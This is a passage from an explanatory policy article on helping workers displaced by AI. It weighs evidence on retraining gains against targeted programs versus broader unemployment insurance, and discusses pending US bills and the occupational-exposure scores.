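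The matched sample includes only about one in 15 of the training spells. States had recorded the occupation codes needed for matching in just 22% of them, although trainees with and without codes looked similar. The economists also required earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three after it. This excludes people who trained and then found no work, and anyone who had already been unemployed for six months when she enrolled. The economists report nearly identical results without the earnings requirement. But the main estimate measures pay among people who found jobs, and someone deciding whether to retrain also needs to know how likely she is to find one.

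We also don't know how long the gains lasted, because the study followed people for only three quarters. Trainees stayed in the program one to two quarters longer than their matches, and people in the sample had earned about $10,000 a quarter beforehand. Someone who gave up one quarter's pay to train would need almost seven quarters of the extra $1,470 to make it back, and a 62-year-old clerk might retire before then.

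The gains came mostly from the latest years in the data, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and his coauthors suggest that a training certificate helps more when firms have to consider people they would normally turn down. If so, retraining would help least when AI displaces many people at once. However, Card and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found some evidence that such programs work better in weak job markets.

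The study doesn't compare people by adaptive capacity, so it doesn't show whether training helps low-scoring workers more than high-scoring ones. It does rank occupations by how well their former workers moved into better-paid, more AI-intensive jobs, with legal, computer and arts occupations near the top. But clerical occupations make up most of the vulnerable group, so a program that chose people by how much they would gain from this kind of retraining could favor different workers from one that chose them by need. Clerks may do better with training for less exposed work. The economists' data could help test this, because many people in the study's most exposed fifth of occupations were former office clerks.

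### Targeted help or broader protection

In its summary, Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI will affect workers unevenly, so policy should be targeted and adaptive rather than sweeping. Limited budgets are a strong reason to target help. If people lost their jobs at the same rate throughout the highly exposed group, a program for the ten vulnerable occupations could spend six times as much on each displaced person as a program open to the whole group on the same budget. It could pay for a year of training and living costs instead of a short course.

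Targeted help could also respond to job losses that barely change the national unemployment rate. If a quarter of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers became unemployed, the rate would rise by only about one percentage point. That might be too small to trigger a program that starts only when unemployment is high across the economy.

Supporters of broader protection would rather improve unemployment insurance, the joint federal and state system that temporarily replaces part of a laid-off worker's pay. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that this system already exists in all 50 states and can respond to many kinds of shock. Unemployment insurance also doesn't depend on predicting which occupations AI will affect, so an accountant who loses her job can claim benefits even if every exposure score for accountants was wrong.

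The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (2026) recommends larger and longer benefits and wider, more consistent eligibility. The institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, warns that a separate program for AI job losses would be hard to design because someone would have to decide which losses AI had caused, and that Congress might not renew it. Deciding which losses AI caused is a serious problem. If a firm buys AI software, loses a major client and lays off ten clerks in the same month, even the firm may not know how many of the ten it would have kept without the software.

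Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of AI job losses does not justify delaying help for workers. Better support for displaced workers would be useful even if AI displaced few people, because millions lose their jobs for other reasons.

But unemployment insurance excludes millions of people, including entry-level, self-employed, part-time and gig workers, according to Equitable Growth. A graduate no firm has hired usually can't claim it, and a freelance translator may not be able to either. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Equitable Growth also questions whether the system could support millions of displaced workers.

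Broader protection can still give relatively more to people with less. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October, would set a minimum formula for weekly benefits. States would have to replace at least 75% of a worker's average weekly pay in her best recent quarter, up to a cap. The cap could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week and the cap is at that minimum, the results would be:

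| | Usual weekly pay | 75% of pay | Benefit after the $800 cap | Share of pay replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | $900 | $675 | $675 | 75% |
| Web designer | $1,800 | $1,350 | $800 | 44% |

*The wages are invented.*

The secretary would keep a larger share of her pay, although the web designer would get more dollars. Nobody would need to look up their adaptive capacity scores. Raising the cap would shift more money to well-paid workers. Some proposals that Brookings has reviewed would have a similar effect because their benefits would be large enough to replace white-collar incomes. That would help highly exposed professionals, most of whom are already comparatively well placed to adapt, according to the study.

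Policymakers can combine targeted help with broader protection. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends stronger unemployment insurance plus several kinds of retraining, since no one knows which will work best. Cash benefits seem better offered broadly, because a wrongly excluded worker needs money immediately. The scores are more useful for deciding where to offer extra career advice or test new training courses, as long as people from other occupations can also apply.

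### No known use in law

No US bill or program is known to use the adaptive capacity scores, which is not surprising because the scores are less than a year old. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills from the year to mid-March 2026, but Manning and Aguirre released their paper after most of that year had passed.

Members of Congress have since proposed several kinds of help. Wyden's bill would base unemployment benefits on past earnings and let them last for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). It also includes "transition wages" for people who retrain. In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, with money from the companies that benefit most from AI. Many other recent bills would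 create training programs, CBS News reported in October.

Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes the closest match to the study's proposals, an effort by two senators, one from each party, to get better data on how AI is affecting work. Such data could help test the scores even if the senators never use the scores themselves.

Any program that based eligibility on the scores would also need reliable records of people's occupations. Labor Department officials told Hyman and his coauthors that most states don't include occupation in their unemployment insurance wage records. An agency would have to rely on what applicants and employers told it, and small differences in job titles could decide who qualified. For example, someone who did both general and legal secretarial work at a small law firm could reasonably claim either title, but only general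 secretaries would qualify as vulnerable.
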